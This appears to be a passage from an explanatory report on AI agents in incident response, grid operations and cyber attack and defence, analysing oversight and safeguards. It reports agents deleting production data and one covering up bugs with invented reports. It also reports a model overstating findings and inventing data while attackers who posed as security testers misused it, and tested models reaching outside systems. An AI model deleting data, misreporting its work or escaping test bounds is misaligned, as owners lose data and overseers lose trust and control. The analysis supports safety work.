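The PocketOS deletion was an attempted repair. Companies also use agents specifically to make repairs, because outages are expensive and often happen at night. An incident-response agent receives an alert, reads logs and measurements, applies a fix and checks whether the alert has cleared. If it hasn't, the agent tries something else.

Letting an agent fix production systems is dangerous because each fix changes the system it is diagnosing. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by basing further actions on it. Venkata's example begins with an agent restarting an unhealthy service.

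Suppose a shop's website is slow because its database is close to its limit of 500 connections. The site runs as ten copies, each holding 45 connections. An agent misreads the slowness as a fault in the website and restarts all ten copies. They lose the data they were keeping in memory and all request it again from the database, which slows down further. The agent takes the continuing alert as a sign that the site needs more capacity and doubles the number of copies to twenty. They try to open 900 connections, and the database starts refusing them. The payment service uses the same database, so it fails too, which sets off a new alert for the agent to respond to. Restarting copies and adding more are both standard remedies, but together they have left the shop unable to take payments. The restarts have also erased some of the evidence an engineer would need to find the original fault.

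People make this mistake too, but Abdelwahab argues that they are more likely to stop and ask for help once they realise something is wrong, whereas an agent tends to keep going. This observation comes from a cloud host and has no figures to support it, but there is some reason to believe it, because an agent carries a wrong first diagnosis into every later step. The simplest protection is a hard limit on repairs. For example, software outside the model could allow one restart and then call an engineer if the alert has not cleared within five minutes. This would sacrifice some of the agent's speed, but only when its first diagnosis was probably wrong.

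### What agents may do without approval

Several companies sell agents that can change live systems, and the agents' default settings differ. Railway's agent manages services, diagnoses failed deployments and proposes changes to customers' code. Abdelwahab writes that the agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. This is a sensible safeguard, but actions that destroy nothing can also cause outages, as the doubling of the website's copies shows.

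Customers can also connect an outside agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code, through Railway's MCP server. The customer chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the server offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The setup would have prevented the PocketOS agent from using an old token, but only if no such token had been left on the machine.

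Amazon told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default and that users configure which actions it may take on its own. But people switch off prompts that slow them down. Replit changed its product within days of Lemkin's accident. According to SaaStr, Replit's agent now works on a separate development database by default, and users can discuss plans in a mode that changes nothing. SaaStr still doubts that these changes can enforce a real code freeze. Anthropic, by contrast, has made Claude Code's automated check the default on most plans.

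### How exposed is this setting?

Harm can happen very fast, but the system's owner has unusual control over the review window. If a person needs ten minutes to notice and check a deletion, the ratio of time available to time needed is 0.015 for the nine seconds at PocketOS. Railway's new 48-hour delay would raise it to 288 for the same agent making the same error.

Reversibility varies more within this setting than the other criteria do. Programmers developed good ways to protect systems from their own mistakes long before agents existed. Tests catch many bad changes before release, and version control keeps every earlier version of the code, so a team can roll back a faulty release in minutes. But these methods mostly protect code, and the agents in the worst cases acted directly on data and infrastructure. No test suite runs before an API call, and customer records such as last week's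 car reservations are not kept in version control. Replit's rollback did cover the database, and it worked once a person ignored the agent and tried it.

A separate copy of the data makes the biggest difference to recovery. In November 2026, an agent assigned to correct page numbers deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The professor recovered them from Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports. Even a full recovery does not undo the hours without service. The rental firms, for example, needed their data on Saturday but did not have it back until Monday.

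Agents that maintain software are less exposed to adversaries than agents that constantly deal with strangers, because they mostly read their own company's code and logs. But they also read software packages, bug reports and web pages written by outsiders, and the risk rises as they use more of this material.

The stakes depend on what relies on the system. The Amazon interruption affected one spending tool in one region, while the smaller PocketOS failure stopped its customers from doing business. None of these cases brought down a whole cloud provider, but an agent with broad permissions at a provider could affect thousands of companies at once.

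Monitoring detects failures better here than in most kinds of work, but is worse at preventing them. Cloud services log commands and customers complain quickly when a service stops, so engineers can usually establish what happened, though often only after the harm. An agent hiding a problem without causing an outage is harder to notice. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and reports.

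Most of the exposure comes from a small part of the work: deleting or overwriting live data, and changing systems that many others depend on. Owners can block agents from using some of these commands without losing much, because few routine tasks need them. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how the database company Prisma removed the reset command from its software for this reason. Prisma has a product to sell, and its change covers only its own tool. An agent that finds an access token with enough permissions can still send the deletion straight to the cloud host.

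## How far do agents run power, water and other physical systems?

Most of the agents that power companies described in 2026 advise people, who then operate the equipment. News reports often also use "AI" or "agent" for narrow control software, much of it older than language models, that automatically adjusts one kind of equipment. Language-model agents that can open a breaker or a valve themselves are much harder to find. Physical damage can take longer to fix than lost data, since a utility may wait more than a year for a new large transformer, while a company can restore a deleted database from a copy.

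### The layers of industrial control

Operational technology is the term for computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In a town's water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A controller, a small, rugged computer running fixed rules, starts the pump when the tower is 60% full and stops it at 90%. A screen in the control room shows the level and lets an operator change those two settings. Above these control systems, ordinary office systems schedule maintenance and buy electricity.

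The tower's safety system is separate from the controller. A float switch near the top, with its own wiring, cuts power to the pump if the water rises that far. If an agent changed the stopping level from 90% to 120%, the controller would keep pumping, but the float switch would still stop the pump. Chemical plants and power stations also use separate sensors, logic and valves to shut equipment down when pressure or temperature passes a limit. These physical limits hold as long as nobody connects the safety system to the network the agent can reach.

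Safety systems protect only against the dangers their designers anticipated. If the agent set the pump never to start, the float switch would do nothing and the town would run out of water.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes where AI is used in these layers. Predictive models are typically used close to the equipment, to spot early signs of a fault. Language models are typically used in the business systems, often on data exported from the plant.

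### Why some protection can't wait for a person

A short circuit on a transmission line can draw many times the normal current, and nearby generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a few tenths of a second. Dispatch, the choice of how much each power station generates, deals with slower changes, such as demand rising over hours or an overloaded line heating up and sagging over minutes. The times below are approximate and vary between grids.

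| Task | Time available | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short circuit | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds | Relay and circuit breaker |
| Arrest a fall in frequency | A few seconds | Automatic controls on generators |
| Correct small imbalances | Every few seconds | Control-centre software |
| Dispatch power stations | About 5 minutes | Software that operators oversee |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Up to about 30 minutes | Operators |
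| Approve planned repairs | Days to months | Engineers |

A relay has about a tenth of a second to act. If a person needed ten minutes to check its decision, that would be about 6,000 times too long, so relays have acted unsupervised for generations. Engineers accept this because a relay follows a few rules that they can test exhaustively. A language model typically takes a second or more to produce a tool call, so it is too slow to replace a relay, however accurate it is.

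The slower tasks are also getting faster. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, a notice from a regional reliability body, warns that data centres and other large new loads can suddenly disconnect from the grid or oscillate, making it harder for operators to respond in real time.

### What operators have deployed

The California ISO, which coordinates the grid across much of the western United States, uses language-model agents every night to review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives the account of their supplier, OATI. Owners of power stations and lines submit more than 700 new requests a day, which take analysts about 40 hours to review. The agents analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies before the analysts arrive. Another agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts.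 The analysts see the evidence and make the final decisions.

The work is mostly reviewing planned outages, some of which the operator considers months ahead, although Khuhro presents it as AI in a live control room. Khuhro also gives no figure for how often the agents miss a dangerous request. That figure matters because analysts who start from a list of flagged requests may look less closely at the others.

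In Hangzhou, the agent's advice is closer to real time. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) describes a dispatcher who typed in a problem with a heavily loaded substation during a heatwave. The agent, Guangqing, drafted a plan for rerouting power, and dispatchers base their orders on such plans. The dispatcher estimated that this saved at least half an hour. Guangqing also automatically texts maintenance staff the likely cause of a dip in voltage. Nobody reviews these texts before they are sent, but a wrong one wastes little more than a phone call.

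Shenzhen's system, Lingxi, comes closest to running equipment. 罗 (2026) reports in *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* that it checks a switching order in under 20 seconds, while a dispatcher takes about 30 minutes. In 2026 it also became part of the grid's "self-healing", which isolates a fault and reconnects the customers around it. On the local 10-kilovolt network, successful self-healing takes 1.5 minutes on average. 罗 calls Lingxi the dispatchers' assistant and does not specify whether anyone approves each switching step. Self-healing is older than language models, so conventional software may still do the switching while Lingxi helps choose the strategy.

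Lingxi also filters alarms, which has cut the number of signals a dispatcher monitors from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. Most of the signals it removes are invalid or minor, but if it removes a serious one by mistake, the dispatcher gets no recommendation to review. An agent can therefore take consequential actions without supervision even if it controls no equipment.

Some of the largest claims are hard to interpret. ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) reports 41 agents in the state-owned group's power generation business alone, but not how many of them can operate equipment. The same announcement covers driverless trucks that haul material around the clock at opencast mines. The trucks act on the physical world, but driving them doesn't require a language model. China Southern Power Grid (2026) describes an agent with a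 more modest job, writing network planning reports.

Automatic control by narrower software is well established. Google announced in 2018 that a machine-learning system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. The system sent new settings every few minutes, and a local controller checked them against safety limits before applying them. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes similar software that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that AI in China schedules when connected electric cars charge or feed power back to the grid, within limits that their owners set. These cars are part of "virtual power plants", which pool many small devices. In June 2026 these plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

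Much of the American work on agents for control rooms is still research. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AI tools with Amazon in a research control room, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports. Khuhro describes a design from the same laboratory in which agents check a recommendation with conventional power-flow software before making it. This is a sensible use of a language model, because the physics calculations do not depend on the text it generates.

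None of these cases shows that a language-model agent switches high-voltage equipment without human approval. Nearly all of them involve electricity, so they leave open whether such an agent controls a waterworks, a factory line or a warehouse somewhere.

### Human oversight and fallback

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons include invented information, slow responses and the risk that a problem will escalate before anyone notices. Where AI updates control logic, they want points at which a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds or by readings from other sensors.

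They also ask that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators decide in advance what level of performance triggers the switch. Data should flow out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant.

The May 2026 joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter in places. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that handles email, but a water pump may have to keep running, so in a plant this rule works only with the fallback to conventional control.

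A newer information sheet from the US National Security Agency, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, covers access more than approval. It recommends continuously checking every user, device and communication, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside the network.

All of this is advice. A post on Energy Central notes that the mandatory security standards for the North American grid contain nothing for or against AI, because most of them predate generative AI. Manual fallback depends on staff who still know how to run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes those skills. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' AI use identified "growing dependency" as a risk.

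### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. No AI agent was involved. The software could not handle the data in the update, and because it ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

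CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days, more than a hundred times as long as it took to withdraw the update, and about 99% after ten days.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once. If it had first sent the file to a thousand machines and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed only those. A new version of a model that many utilities' agents share needs the same kind of staged release. ECNS reports, for instance, that China Energy's agents all run on one in-house model.

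### How bad could a failure be?

The worst plausible loss is larger than in most software work, because hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks all need electricity. Even a local failure can be expensive. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* notes that one wrong step in restarting an offshore oil field can lose a week's production.

Operators can close a breaker again in seconds, but they can't reverse the harm from hours without heating or repair a burnt-out transformer remotely. Independent safety systems make permanent damage less likely, often by shutting equipment down, which can itself cut off supply.

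Staff watch large grids around the clock, and customers notice a power cut at once. Small utilities have much less protection. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes an executive who describes a water utility where one IT employee handles everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-assisted attacks on such controllers. An agent in a closed control room reads little that outsiders can write, but connecting it to email or the web would give attackers another way in.

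Agents could also cause trouble even if none of them makes an obvious error. RAND researchers simulated a power grid thousands of times. As more grid operators used AI, overall performance began to decline because the operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected actions. The simulation suggests that testing each operator's system separately would miss some of the risk.

The exposure from language-model agents is probably modest for now, because people still approve most of the actions that could do serious harm. It would rise quickly if operators gave the agents direct control.

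### Do high stakes keep adoption slow?

The industry already uses agents despite the high stakes. California's agents work every night, Lingxi has run for more than a year, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. China's government is pressing for wider use of AI in energy by 2030.

Software already adjusts building heating and car charging automatically, where one error affects few people, but human dispatchers still issue the orders for Hangzhou's power grid. Industry experts in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) expect people to keep making the key dispatch decisions for a long time.

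The stakes are only part of the explanation. Conventional automation already does the fastest jobs well, and much industrial equipment is too old to connect easily to an AI system. The financial case may also be weak. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators, cites cross-industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. A few years of safe advice might overcome caution about the stakes, but these other obstacles could remain.

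*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) describes a three-stage proposal from a team at South China University of Technology for using AI agents in power grid dispatch. Agents would first help with single tasks such as forecasting, then work across several control desks, and finally carry out coordinated dispatch from end to end under human supervision. The team would confine the agents to a set of safe actions and let people take over. In the last stage, the protection that human supervision offers would depend on whether people could still intervene in time.

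## What are agents doing in cyber attack and defence?

Attackers have much less reason to supervise their agents than power companies or cloud customers, which pay for their own agents' mistakes. Every approval slows an attack down, and if the agent crashes a server, the victim pays for the repair. The attacker may not pay for the AI either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

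Defenders, unlike attackers, are quickly held responsible if an agent makes a mistake such as wrongly cutting a hospital's booking system off from the network. They therefore tend to keep people in charge of the most disruptive actions, although both sides use the same kinds of model.

Much of cyber attack and defence concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider do something the software's owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Defenders try to install the patch before an attacker has an exploit.

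### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. There were about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The work was divided as follows:

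1. People chose the targets. They told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.
2. The agent surveyed the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses, often at several organisations at once.
3. A person read the agent's findings and decided whether to go ahead. In Anthropic's example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.
4. Inside a network, the agent collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened. People approved their use on especially sensitive systems.
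5. The agent searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person then approved what to steal. This took the agent two to six hours and the person five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of the requests, which at times reached several per second. The figure measures activity and is a poor guide to who made the important decisions, since a person chose every target and approved every theft.

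The attackers required human approval before the few steps that matter most, roughly where a careful business would, presumably to protect their own operation. They also had to check the agent's claims, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If so, more accurate models will remove one of the attackers' main reasons for keeping people involved.

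Outside researchers were sceptical. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Other critics complained that Anthropic had left out the indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that security companies normally publish so that possible victims can search for the same intruder. Some were also unimpressed by a handful of successes in about 30 attempts, especially as the group relied mostly on freely available tools. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its report ends by urging security teams to use more AI. These objections cast more doubt on the 80 to 90% figure, which nobody outside the company can recalculate, than on whether the campaign happened.

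### Attacks in 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk by how much the AI contributed to potential harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase. About 69% of the account holders used AI to prepare for attacks by developing tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

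Anthropic's September 2026 report describes much more autonomous attacks. In most of its cyber cases, agents carried out or coordinated the operation directly, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and warns that they are not typical. But the company also reports that the method used in the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

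One of the September cases involves a suspected Russian espionage group with more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Each detection used to gain defenders time, because attackers had to redo the work by hand. Anthropic argues that automation shifts the burden back to defenders, at least in theory.

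Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, which can see only how its own models are used. An attacker who runs an openly available model on private hardware leaves no usage record with any developer.

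### A model withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase among the first to receive access, and says German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks.

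The policy institute IAPS calls this arrangement differential access in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). It is meant to give defenders a head start before attackers obtain a comparable model. This helps only if defenders install the patches in time.

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and assessed finding vulnerabilities separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some commentators had considered the two models equal, partly because they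 relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests had become too easy to separate the two.

The gain in finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so organisations were also searching much harder. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

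Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this work probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That would still help defenders a great deal, because a model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people from investigating flaws that don't exist.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these tests. In three of ten attempts, the model completed a simulation that no other model had completed. But the journalist Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

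The restriction on Mythos-class models may have helped. Anthropic found no use of them in the malicious cyber operations it reported in September, though it can report only what it detects. Testing such models is also risky. Disclosures in July and August 2026 revealed that models undergoing cyber tests had reached the systems of outside organisations, and in one case nobody noticed for months.

### When an attacking agent fails

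Agents used in attacks sometimes fail to do what the attacker wants, and many of these failures help the victim. For example, an agent that makes up a password can't log in with it. The dangerous failures do more damage than the attacker wanted or harm someone the attacker didn't mean to target.

The worst precedent is NotPetya, a destructive program that predates AI agents. Russian military hackers released it against organisations in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread on its own to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. An AI agent that chooses its own next target could also hit organisations its owner didn't mean to attack, and the owner might not care.

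Unlike a crash, which takes a moment, a theft can take hours. The attacker could often stop the agent in time but doesn't want to, and the victim can intervene only after noticing the intrusion.

**Reversibility.** A company can change stolen passwords and rebuild damaged servers, but it cannot make a thief forget its customers' records.

When an agent carries out an attack, the victim's security staff want it to fail and control much of what it reads. They can set up decoy servers or leave false credentials for it to find. This control also lets them use prompt injection against the attacker's agent.

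Losses from cyber operations fall on other people and can spread widely. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

**Monitoring.** The 2025 attackers had detailed records, because the agent documented its own work, but victims rarely see an attacker's logs.

The person best placed to prevent the harm therefore has no reason to do so, unlike in any legitimate use of agents. Hard limits have to come from the company that runs the model or from the defences the agent meets.

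### What defenders automate

Agents can do the first sorting of security alerts, which security teams call triage. A large organisation gets far more alerts than its analysts can read, and most are harmless. If an accountant's laptop triggers an alert by copying thousands of files at three in the morning, an agent can check whether the accountant is travelling or a backup is due, then close the alert or pass it to an analyst with a summary.

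If the evidence points to an intruder, the next step is to isolate the laptop. Software blocks its connections to everything except the security team's tools, so the intruder can't use it to reach other machines. The team then looks for the vulnerability that let the intruder in and patches it on other machines. How closely people supervise these steps usually depends on how disruptive a mistake would be.

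| Step | Usual supervision | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | None for each alert | An intruder goes unnoticed |
| Isolating a laptop or account | Often automatic if the evidence is strong | One person can't work |
| Isolating a central server | A person usually decides | Everyone who relies on it loses service |
| Searching code for vulnerabilities | None while the search runs | Maintainers waste time on false reports |
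| Writing a patch | A person usually reviews it | The flaw remains, or a new one appears |
| Installing a patch | Automatic on many phones and browsers, often tested first on business servers | An outage |

Security software could isolate devices automatically before language-model agents existed. Microsoft Defender, for example, can cut off a device or disable an account without human approval when it detects strong evidence of an attack in progress. An administrator can reverse either action.

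Automatic discovery and patching of software flaws were still experimental in August 2025, when the US military's research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

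The contest showed that a machine could do the whole job, but conditions were convenient because the organisers could test each patch against a flaw they had planted themselves. Maintainers of a real program also have to consider whether a patch will break other people's software that depends on the old behaviour, which tests may not cover.

Companies have since used such tools on their own products. In reports that Epoch AI collected from organisations in Project Glasswing, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that models of this class did a year's worth of penetration testing (practice attacks) in under three weeks. Patches have remained under closer supervision. When Google introduced its patch-writing agent CodeMender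 in October 2025, researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

Agents can search for vulnerabilities around the clock, but people still decide what to do about most of them. In October 2026, this imbalance became a public emergency.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. One full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintain it, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In 2024, one of PHP's developers noticed signs of a problem in how it handles running out of memory. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that nobody had yet found a way to exploit it, and that the developers could not agree on a fix that wouldn't cause other problems.

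On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security company Wiz and OpenAI later found further attack routes, and PHP's developers had two critical vulnerabilities to fix, together known as PHP2Shell.

In the PHP incident, AI tools helped, but people did much of the work. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes the consultant Daniel Card as saying that Calif used a model but a person decided where to look. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers say the exploit was at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve, and that advanced models made it much easier. This fits Epoch AI's view that the recent leap has been more in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding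 them.

PHP's developers planned to release the patches on 22 October, after privately giving them to the companies that distribute PHP. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives most of the following timeline, in UTC. The first entry comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to use the flaws |
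| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online, with false details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP issues a warning and brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases patched software over six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

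The early release was dangerous because attackers can compare patched and unpatched software to find the flaw. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and soon millions.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not patch immediately. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took systems offline, as did parts of Wikipedia. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the site that carried its advice on the problem.

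Far fewer attacks succeeded than people had feared. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by 29 October. Another security company, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls, most attacked on 23 and 24 October. It suspects a Chinese group, which started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 targets. The intruders left backdoors on most of the compromised machines and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. One firewall they attacked crashed and never came back online. Dream found evidence of Claude Code and two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek and Kimi, but this does not establish how much of the attack an agent carried out.

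Check Point, which sells security gateways, reported campaigns against its products from 30 October, some using tools that destroy data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). But about three weeks after the patches came out, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts. Most attempts failed because an attacker needs precise details of the server, which are hard to get from outside. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 adds that amateurs had used AI to generate many of the exploits in circulation, and that these did not work.

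Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of break-ins doesn't prove that it did, since shutting down and patching may have prevented others. But nearly a week after the release, 32.5 million services still showed a vulnerable version number, according to data from the scanning company Censys cited in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). If the attack had been easy, many of those services would have been broken into. Some were probably safe, because some distributors fix a flaw without changing the version number, and some break-ins may not have been discovered yet. Even so, the difficulty of the attack probably protected more websites than the rush to patch did, and a future flaw may be easier to exploit.

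About 4.3 million services upgraded on 22 October and about as many did the next day, but daily upgrades then fell sharply. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched. That same day, PHP released fixes for 18 more vulnerabilities. A security company had used AI to find at least one of them.

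The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites industry reports that the typical time before attackers exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025. The median time organisations took to finish patching rose from 32 days to 43. Faster discovery does little for defenders who are already five weeks behind attackers, and it gives small teams more reports to read. PHP's developers also had to handle more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

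In this episode, people leaked the details, published too early and delayed the original fix. No defensive agent failed. PHP2Shell is therefore evidence of how much pressure AI can put on human defenders, and of why they might want to automate more of their work.

### Isolation at machine speed

The strongest reason for automatic isolation is that a person may be too slow. The intruders who gained full control of a cloud account in three hours left enough time for an analyst to judge nine alerts at 20 minutes each. If nine others were already in the queue when the alert about the intrusion arrived, the analyst would finish judging it after 200 minutes, 20 minutes too late.

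An agent that only sorts alerts could solve this by moving the serious alert to the front of the queue, and a person could still approve the isolation. Automatic isolation helps most when nobody is on duty or when an attack moves too fast to wait for approval. Ransomware, for example, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, can spread through a network in minutes.

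False alarms are the main drawback of automatic isolation, and there are more of them than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 alerts a month, of which ten are real attacks. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts, which is about 100. It would isolate 109 machines, and 92% of them would not be under attack. At these rates, automatic isolation is worthwhile only if stopping a real attack at once, instead of waiting for a person, prevents more than eleven times the harm a false alarm causes.

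Automatically isolating laptops is probably worthwhile. If a wrongly isolated laptop costs $500 in lost work, each attack stopped early has to save only about $5,600. For a server that runs an online shop, a false alarm might cost $20,000, and each attack stopped early would have to save more than $220,000. Having a person check all 109 cases takes about 36 hours a month, which costs little by comparison. These numbers are invented, but a security team could substitute its own.

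Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. An attacker who learns what activity makes the agent isolate a server can imitate that activity and cause the defender to shut down its own operations.

Defences that many customers share can fail everywhere at once, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024. During PHP2Shell, Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, rules that block known forms of the attack. The rules protected many unpatched sites, but a faulty one could have blocked ordinary visitors to all of them. In December 2025, Cloudflare had a similar accident when a hurried change to protect customers from another software flaw caused errors for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for roughly 28% of its web traffic. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with the power to issue such rules could make the same mistake faster.

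Judged on the five criteria, defence has one clear advantage over attack: its most drastic common action, isolating a machine, is easy to undo. Isolation takes seconds, but the harm grows the longer the machine is disconnected, so someone who reconnects it after ten minutes prevents most of the harm. A bad patch can be harder to reverse if it has altered data. What is at risk depends on the machine, and ranges from one accountant's morning of work to a hospital's records.

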